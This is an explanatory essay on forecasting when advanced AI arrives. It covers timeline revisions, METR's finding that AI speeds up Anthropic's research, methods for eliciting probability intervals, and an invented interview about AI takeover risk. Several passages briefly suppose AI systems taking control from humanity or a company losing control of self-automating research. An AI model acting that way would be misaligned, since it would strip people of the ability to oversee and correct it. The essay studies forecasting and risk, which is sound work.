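The April revision came mostly from coding agents improving faster than either man had expected. The project relied heavily on the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

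The November revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. It thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI) describes one of the main pieces of evidence, the test scores of every model Anthropic has built, which start to climb about twice as steeply around October 2025. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up.

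Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In March, Kokotajlo had given only a 28% chance of reaching that milestone by January 2029.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for this forecast, the project's latest, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most convincing. Lifland and colleagues also tried simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations use Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

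Paul Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's board, gave an even more urgent warning that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes Christiano's prediction as a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Neither version includes a numerical probability or a median date, so readers can't plot it as a forecast distribution. According to Mother Jones, most people who share Christiano's worries expect such risks in a few years, not a few months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

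The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks behind these forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data that Google and OpenAI released on how well AI does their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks had implied horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

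A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work doubled every four months, it would reach the benchmark figure in 20 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. At one doubling a year, reaching the benchmark figure would take five years.

METR and Naam could both be right about the present, because AI can speed up research by doing many short, well-defined tasks while still failing at long, messy ones. They differ more on what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out extra computing power. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress could slow when spending does.

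### Why an uncertain speed gives a long tail

The time needed to reach a milestone is the distance left divided by the speed. When the speed is uncertain, dividing by it stretches the late end of the forecast interval much further than the early end.

Suppose AI has to improve by 12 doublings, starting at the end of 2026, and a forecaster considers six growth rates equally likely.

| Doublings per year | Years needed | Arrival |
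|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | end of 2028 |
| 5 | 2.4 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 3 | end of 2029 |
| 3 | 4 | end of 2030 |
| 2 | 6 | end of 2032 |
| 1 | 12 | end of 2038 |

The rates are evenly spaced, but the dates cluster early. Two of the six fall in 2029, which makes it the mode. The median is mid-2030, halfway between the third and fourth dates. The average wait is 4.9 years, so the mean date is late 2031.

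Now suppose the forecaster becomes less sure, doubling the fastest rate to 12 a year and halving the slowest to one every two years. The earliest date becomes one year earlier, at the end of 2027, while the latest becomes twelve years later, at the end of 2050. The mode and median don't change, but the mean moves to 2033.

METR's range has the same effect. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace and 16 months away at three times, assuming no further acceleration. Further acceleration would make the dates even more sensitive, because small differences in how quickly AI speeds up its own development compound with each new model.

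### Doubts about the model, the milestone and the world

The model that turns growth rates into dates is another source of uncertainty. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in late 2025, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The rebuilding changed the forecasters' views more than the new evidence of the preceding months had. The largest part of the shift, about two years, came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had overstated this speedup, partly because of a bug.

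Changing one assumption moved Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder by five years. With his other settings fixed, it arrived in 2029 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and in 2034 if they grew exponentially. A few years of data can't settle which curve is right, but he preferred the faster one because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

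Lifland's adjustments show how this kind of doubt lengthens the tail. His version of the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90% date of 2062. To allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, he made the median about a year and a half later and the 90% date 23 years later.

An unclear milestone would widen the forecast interval even if everyone knew how fast AI would improve. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo wonders whether a one-month time horizon is enough for an automated coder or whether it needs a horizon of a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, or a little over ten doublings. Those doublings would take about three and a half years at four months each, or about ten years at one year each.

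Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can agree that they were once below the cloud and are now above it, without agreeing on when they entered it. Similarly, the concept of AGI is useful for planning ahead, but less useful when AI is close to the threshold.

Survey answers depend heavily on how researchers define the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by AI models under human direction, compares two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

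Politics and accidents add more uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's November forecast leaves out the possibility of a substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that pushes it past that date. The unconditional probability is 75% × 60%, or 45%. Lifland and colleagues urge the whole industry to pause. If it did, their forecast could not be tested, because it covers only a world without such a slowdown.

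Other shocks could delay AI without anyone intending it. Ord mentions the collapse of an investment bubble, which might cause the leading companies to fail, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would cut off the West's largest source of chips.

Finally, the current approach to AI might stall. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives several possible reasons. AI may be harder to improve near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. It may need a kind of continuous learning on the job that written notes can't replace. A shortage of computing power around 2028 may also slow progress more than people expect. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

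If progress might stall permanently, a forecast interval can have no upper end. If the forecaster in the six-rate example adds a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives, each rate's probability drops from 16.7% to 13.3%, and the median moves only to the end of 2030. But the cumulative probability never rises above 80%, so the forecaster can't give a date by which the milestone is 90% likely to have arrived, and the mean no longer exists.

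### What went wrong with "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman in 2027. That year was the team's mode, or single most likely year, and their medians were later, but many readers took it as the date by which the team expected this to happen. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of self-improvement, had already slipped to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and changing the story would have been annoying. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031.

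The AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, prompting news stories about a delay. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* found that several outlets had compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of a new one. Some had also implied that the authors were confident about 2027, or credited Kokotajlo with dates that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's settings.

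The size of Kokotajlo's delay depends on which numbers a reader compares.

| Comparison for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | about one year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | two to three years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | three to four years |

He had moved his forecast later, but the mixed comparison exaggerates the change. It also makes the original forecast look like a failed prediction, even though it had always allowed for later dates. The project accepted that the mistake was easy to make, since it had not prominently displayed its old medians or new mode. The single year in the title probably added to the confusion.

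In April 2025, the project's authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but that it would more likely than not arrive later. In November 2026, they said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. If the year ends without one and nobody has slowed development, that will count much more heavily against the November forecast than against the 2025 scenario. Readers who remember only the title "AI 2027" will probably treat the two as the same failed prediction.

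### One person's doubt and disagreement between people

A panel's forecasts can span decades because each member is unsure, because the members disagree, or both. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord shows three 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. They came from Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra (a forecasting researcher) and Ege Erdil (a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI). Their medians were far apart, but each forecaster gave a wide range of dates, and the ranges overlapped considerably.

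Statisticians can use variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to separate the spread within each forecast from the spread between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives equal chances to 2030 and 2040, and another gives equal chances to 2040 and 2050. Each forecaster's dates are five years from that forecaster's average, so the variance within each forecast is 25. The two averages, 2035 and 2045, are each five years from the overall average of 2040, so the variance between forecasters is also 25. Pooling all four dates gives a variance of 50, half from each source.

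The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the total variation in LEAP's forecasts to the same two sources, in about the same proportions. With an even split, settling every disagreement about the average date would halve the variance. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and is measured in years, would fall by only 29%, from 7.1 years to 5 in the example.

Ord thinks each forecaster should also take account of the disagreement. A narrow interval implies that equally well-informed people who expect a different date are almost certainly wrong. If both forecasters in the example took his advice fully, each would give 25% to 2030, 50% to 2040 and 25% to 2050. The variance would still be 50, but all of it would be within each forecast. Widening the interval again to allow for expert disagreement would then count that disagreement twice.

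Different information and definitions explain only part of the disagreement among experts. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organizations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Lifland and Erdil, for example, differ on how much can be learned from benchmark scores about progress towards AGI, so they could agree that a score was correct and still keep their different timelines.

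Kokotajlo and Lifland now have medians in the same year, but they share a model, an employer and much of their evidence. Forecasters more widely still disagree. In a July interview given before METR's report, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

### Have the early dates been early enough?

If a forecaster's 80% intervals are well calibrated, about one event in ten happens before the interval starts and one in ten after it ends. The project's major milestones have not happened yet, so nobody can count the misses. Forecasts with shorter deadlines provide some indirect evidence of calibration.

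Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd had forecast that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

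Results were more mixed in Epoch AI's review of forecasts for the end of 2025. The 421 forecasters had mostly signed up through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
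| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The revenue question shows how hard it is to forecast growth even one year ahead. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion.

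People with long timelines did slightly better on these questions than people with short ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results mostly test central guesses, and an outcome can be far from the median but still inside the interval. The errors in Todd's review are also related, because a single burst of rapid progress makes every slow forecast wrong at once, so dozens of misses may count as only one independent error.

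The AI Futures Project has a more direct test of its early tail. In August, even its most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate. With well-calibrated forecasts, 4% events still happen about once in 25 tries, and the true speed-up could be smaller, since METR's range for all causes starts at 1.3. One such miss is a reason to doubt the model, but it doesn't prove that its intervals are too narrow.

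Repeated revisions in one direction would be more worrying, because a forecaster who expects future evidence to raise a probability should raise it now. The direction of later revisions should therefore be hard to predict. The two men's revisions are less one-sided than those on the website Metaculus, where the average AGI forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years. That drop suggests that Metaculus users had long given too little weight to early dates.

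| | Early forecast | Earliest median before 2026 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | about 2070 (in 2018) | 2027 (December 2022 to January 2025) | December 2030 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2060 (in 2021) | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 |

Both forecasts moved earlier by decades, then later by several years during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo may have been slow to make the last change. In December 2025, he wrote that he had private information and expected his next update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines, which was a reason to shorten them immediately.

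The record supports giving more probability to early dates, especially for benchmark scores and company revenue. It doesn't justify ruling out late dates, since fast progress on benchmarks doesn't resolve Naam's doubts about real work. People in laboratory studies of overconfidence usually make their intervals too narrow, which is another reason to keep both ends wide.

### Whether wide intervals are evasive

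Kokotajlo's forecast from March ranges from 2027 to some time after 2050, but it also divides the probability among US presidential terms. The range alone could fairly be criticized as avoiding the question, because few outcomes would count against it.

| Period | Probability of top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|
| By January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
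| Later or never | 24% |

Under these numbers, AI is not certain to reach the milestone by 2029, but it has a 76% chance of reaching it by January 2037. A government that assumed it had more than a decade would be relying on the remaining 24%. A single date such as 2030 would give less information, and listeners would probably take it to mean "between 2029 and 2031".

Two wide forecasts can also disagree sharply. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred, with a median of 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, whereas Kokotajlo gave his own milestone roughly even odds over the same period. Their intervals overlap for decades, but Ord and Kokotajlo would give different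 advice to somebody considering a five-year project.

People can use a wide interval evasively, by picking whichever date suits them. Ord compares this with a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because the uncertainty may last until the forecast events happen, when only crude emergency measures remain.

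Planners can use a wide forecast to work out how much more a slow project has to achieve than a fast one to be worth choosing. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the book has an 80% chance of being in time. Assuming it would be worthless after that, its effect has to be at least 1.25 times that of a project that needs the same resources and takes effect immediately. The effect has to be at least twice as large if the chance that AI comes first is 50%, and five times as large if it is 80%.

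Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to put more effort into preparing for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be doing too much of this preparation and too little work on new research fields, institutions and training that take years to produce results. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* agreed that the distribution should be wide but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Ord and the commenter could accept the same dates and still disagree about where extra work does the most good.

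Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare plans for several possible futures and decide in advance what evidence would make them switch from one plan to another. They suggest revising any plan that assumes long timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Officials could check for both before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

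## Getting a full forecast from one person

A forecaster's dates depend partly on how someone asks for them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), tested this in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI has advanced so much since then that the survey's dates are mainly of historical interest, but the effects of wording still matter to anyone who interviews a forecaster.

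### Two ways to ask for the same curve

Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the respondents answered fixed-probability questions, estimating how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered fixed-year questions, estimating the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years.

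Both versions of the question ask for points on one cumulative curve, so the two groups should have produced roughly the same curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves within each group, and found that the two averages differed widely.

| Version | Respondents | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 875 | 17 |
| Fixed years | 837 | 34 |
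| Both combined | 1,712 | 24 |

The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the survey's overall forecast since 2022. Fixed-year questions also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the gap is unlikely to be a fluke. This may be because asking when the chance will reach 90% encourages people to assume the event will happen, while asking about the next ten years makes a low number feel safe.

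*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found no clear guidance on which version gives more accurate predictions. Researchers still use both. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave each respondent one version or the other, and began the fixed-year version by explaining what 0%, 50% and 100% mean.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect, moving the combined forecast's 50% date from 2047 to 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The survey's definition of full automation of labour does not require employers to use the machines, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap.

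Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap between the dates for tasks and those for occupations. Before dating full automation, respondents had dated the automation of four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named another they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. The wording also differed, since only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

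Some of the survey's answers also had problems that an interviewer could have queried. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers, from 206 people, in which the probability fell as the deadline moved later, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. They discarded 117 more because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the respondent had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people were probably dividing 100% among the dates.

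Some respondents answered "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. The researchers then fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that always approaches 100%, so it gives a 50% date even to a person who thinks the probability will level off at 30%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that simple summaries of the survey give a range, such as 2048 to 2103 for full automation, instead of a median year.

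### Three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording and the average answers.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
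| Future AI advances, no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Adding the 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two points. The researchers may expect almost all of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. Each person saw only one version of the question, so we can't tell which from the results. An interviewer can find out by asking the same person for a probability with the limit and one without it.

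The second row is harder to defend. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

All respondents were given a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will at some point outperform people at every task and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome again had a median of 5%, but its mean was 9%, lower than the mean for any of the three extinction questions, even though respondents had to assume that such machines would arrive. Having to leave room for four other outcomes may have kept the highest answers down.

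### A vote share reported as a probability

Even careful survey designers can lose track of what they asked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

The question had actually asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Critics objected that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true in full. They also pointed out that a share of the vote isn't a probability. For example, a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

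Suppose Asha sees a 25% chance that AI will be so advanced by 2030 that 92% of the panel chooses the rapid scenario, and a 75% chance that nobody does. On average, she expects a share of 23%. Ben is certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Both can answer "23%", although Asha gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance of winning the vote and Ben gives it none.

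The institute corrected its report. An interviewer can avoid the problem by asking separately what share of the panel will choose the scenario and how likely the scenario is to get the most votes.

### Percentages and long odds

The format of the answer can matter far more than the wording of the question. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates about extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

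| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. To separate their effects, the institute would need four groups: percentages and odds, each with and without examples. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's topics for further research.

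The result suggests that an AI researcher who writes "5%" might mean something far smaller. But Katja Grace, who leads the researcher survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people who really believe 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, and that it's hard to see how they would get to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny numbers too.

Grace adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher figures. This is weaker evidence, because people who are already worried are more likely to think about the subject. Her other arguments make it unlikely that the median researcher really believes the risk is one in a million, but nobody has given the researchers the odds test. The graduates may have had no settled belief that either format could measure.

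For risks below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that counts of expected cases may work better than percentages. It warns against using "1 in X" with a changing X, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. With a fixed total of 100,000 cases, these risks become 143 and 200, which are easy to compare.

Very small answers also need a check on the reasoning behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk assumes that the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

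> P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose a forecaster has an argument that the risk is one in a million, but admits a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw contributes ten in a million, so the total risk is about eleven times the original figure.

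### Why intervals come out too narrow

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, it typically does only about half the time. Expertise doesn't reliably help. In one experiment, information technology professionals and university students were about equally overconfident. The professionals' ranges were centred closer to the right answers but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

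Asking for each end of an interval separately helps somewhat. To get an 80% interval, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for a number with a 90% chance of being too low, and then for one with a 90% chance of being too high. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, describe the improvement as modest. In a comparison of the two methods cited by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author, 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a single range, and 57% when they gave each end separately.

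People are also less sure of an interval when they judge it than when they make it. In research that Haran and colleagues review, some participants produced 90% intervals that were too narrow, and other participants gave those intervals less than a 90% chance of containing the answer. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) studied this effect in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*.

Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) turned this into a method. They showed people an interval, asked how likely it was to contain the correct answer, and widened or narrowed it until the stated probability matched the target. This reduced overconfidence, but people went back to narrow intervals when they had to produce their own.

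Haran and colleagues' method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), makes people consider every possible answer. They see the whole range divided into bins and give each bin a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. To get a 90% interval, the researchers start with the most likely bin and add neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90%.

| Experiment | Participants | Ordinary 90% intervals that held the answer | SPIES 90% intervals that held the answer |
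|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when 20th-century US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The Pittsburgh participants also gave the two ends of a 90% interval separately, but this time splitting the question left the hit rate unchanged at 74%. Participants in each weather experiment were all forecasting similar days, with highs of 67–73°F in Pittsburgh and 31–40°F in Washington, so those hit rates depend heavily on a few days' weather. The questions about presidents are a better test because the right answers were spread across the century.

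SPIES worked by making the intervals wider. For the presidents, the average interval grew from 18 years to 36, but its centre came no closer to the truth. The effect partly carried over to ordinary intervals, which averaged 21 years among people who had already used SPIES and 16 among those who had not. But even the SPIES intervals contained the true answer well under 90% of the time in two of the three experiments, and the number of bins affected their width. Filling in bins may also reinforce a belief that someone already holds.

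An interviewer also shouldn't push everyone to widen their range. *Wide of the Mark* reports that when researchers asked people about chance events with known odds, their distributions were too wide. A forecaster with good reasons for a narrow interval should be free to keep it.

### The interview, step by step

These findings suggest a procedure that takes about an hour. No experiment has tested the whole procedure on forecasts of AI catastrophe. Its main benefit is exposing contradictions while the forecaster can still resolve them.

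1. **Fix the event.** Write down what would count and what the forecast assumes, clearly enough for a stranger to judge whether it had happened. Explain that a probability "by 2040" includes every earlier year.
2. **Ask for the extremes before the middle.** Assuming the event happens, ask for a year with only a 10% chance that it comes sooner, then for a year with only a 10% chance that it comes later. Ask how each could come about, and only then ask for the median. Someone who starts with a median tends to stay close to it.
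3. **Ask in the other framing.** Name several years and ask for the probability by each, without the assumption that the event happens. Keep the earlier answers out of sight.
4. **Ask for the chance of "never".** Subtract it from 100% to get the probability that the event ever happens. Multiply the probabilities from step 2 by this figure, so that they are comparable with those from step 3.
5. **Compare with a lottery of known odds.** Where the answers conflict, ask which is more likely, the event or a red ball from an urn of 100. Change the number of red balls until the forecaster can't choose.
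6. **Read back the implied yearly risk.** Work out the average hazard rate for each period and ask whether the forecaster has a reason for every rise and fall.
7. **Revise.** Have the forecaster divide 100 points among the periods, including "never", and record the reasons along with the numbers.

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical project in which two of these steps caused trouble. Experts on oesophageal cancer marked several probabilities on a single line, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. An interviewer can avoid this by putting each year on a separate sheet. The experts also found many of the lotteries hard to imagine, because they involved rare or unethical situations. The method was far too slow for the thousands of probabilities the project needed, but it is much more manageable for a forecast with six or seven dates.

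The interviewer in step 5 should ask only which outcome is more likely, and shouldn't offer a prize. If there were a prize, a forecaster might prefer to win it on the red ball simply because money would be useless after a catastrophe.

### An invented interview

At the end of 2026, a software engineer named Mira says her P(doom) is 30%. When the interviewer asks what would count as doom, she explains that she was including dictatorship by people who control powerful AI, and assuming that somebody builds superintelligence. They settle on a narrower event with no conditions: AI systems permanently take effective control of the world from humanity.

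Assuming this happens, Mira gives a 10% chance that it comes by the end of 2030. In her early scenario, a company automates its own research and loses control of the result. She gives a 10% chance that it comes after 2070, perhaps because a treaty holds for decades and then collapses. Her median is 2038.

The interviewer sets those answers aside and asks for probabilities by fixed years. Mira gives 3% by the end of 2030, 8% by 2040, 12% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. She then gives a 75% chance that AI never takes over, which leaves a 25% chance that it does.

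Multiplying her earlier answers by 25% makes the two sets comparable.

| By the end of | 2030 | 2038 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From her dates | 2.5% | 12.5% | | | 22.5% | |
| From fixed years | 3% | | 8% | 12% | | 20% |

The two rows can't both be right, because a cumulative probability can't fall, and the combined curve would fall from 12.5% by 2038 to 8% by 2040, and from 22.5% by 2070 to 20% by 2100. Her dates imply an earlier danger than her percentages do, and the AI researchers' answers showed the same pattern.

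The interviewer turns to the urn. Mira thinks a takeover by 2040 is more likely than drawing one of 8 red balls, but less likely than drawing one of 15. With 11 red balls, she can't say which is more likely. For a takeover at any time, she finds 25 red balls too many and settles on 20. The comparison persuades her that 8% was too low for 2040, though she could have resolved the conflict by keeping 8% and moving her median later.

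With a total of 20%, her original dates give 2% by 2030, 10% by 2038 and 18% by 2070. These fit with 11% by 2040. She leaves 2050 at 12% and lowers 2100 to 19%, so that one percentage point remains for later centuries. The interviewer reads back the yearly risk.

| Period | Draft: points added | Draft: risk per year | Revised: points added | Revised: risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 2 | 0.51% | 2 | 0.51% |
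| 2031–2040 | 9 | 0.96% | 9 | 0.96% |
| 2041–2050 | 1 | 0.11% | 4 | 0.46% |
| 2051–2070 | 6 | 0.35% | 3 | 0.18% |
| 2071–2100 | 1 | 0.04% | 1 | 0.04% |

In the draft, the yearly risk drops by almost 90% in the 2040s and then triples, but Mira has no reason to think the 2040s will be unusually safe. The 12% was left over from when she had put only 8% on the years up to 2040. She raises it to 15%, and the risk after 2040 now declines steadily.

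She also hesitates over the first row, which amounts to a 0.5% risk in each of the next four years. She thinks the risk in 2027 is about 0.1%. That leaves 1.9 percentage points for 2028–2030, or about 0.64% a year, which she accepts because she expects AI to be much more capable by then.

| By the end of | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | | 3% | 8% | 12% | | 20% | 25% |
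| Final curve | 0.1% | 2% | 11% | 15% | 18% | 19% | 20% |

As a last check, Mira divides 100 points among the periods. She puts 80 on "never", 2 on the years up to 2030, 9 on 2031–2040, 4 on 2041–2050, 3 on 2051–2070, 1 on the rest of the century and 1 on everything after it. Seeing "never" next to the other periods lets her reconsider whether 80 is too high or too low, and she keeps it.

Her figure has gone from 30% to 20%, but the two numbers describe different events, so she hasn't necessarily become more optimistic. The final curve is consistent but could still be badly wrong. It is also less exact than it looks, since she might settle on 9 or 14 red balls for 2040 if the interviewer repeated the urn question next week.

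Repeating the interview after some months would show how stable her views are. Researchers seldom do this with AI forecasters. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) matched the answers of 49 researchers from two surveys three years apart. To the team's knowledge, this was the first time anyone had asked the same people again for a forecast of AI progress.

### What SHELF and IDEA add

Mira worked alone with an interviewer, who could have steered her without meaning to. Other fields have protocols that reduce this danger and involve more people. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* credits conservation biologists with important innovations in structured elicitation, and strongly recommends that people who study existential risk learn from such methods.

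The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF. Before the meeting, the organizers compile a dossier of evidence so everyone starts from the same facts, and the experts practise on questions with known answers. Each expert then privately gives a plausible range, followed by a median and quartiles. A trained facilitator fits curves to these judgments, displays them, and asks the experts to explain their differences.

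At the end, the group agrees on one curve for what a rational impartial observer would think after hearing the whole discussion. The experts can still hold different beliefs themselves. Asking what such an observer would think is also useful in a one-person interview, because it separates the forecaster's own impression from a view that allows for other people's opinions. Geoffrey Hinton made this distinction with his two figures.

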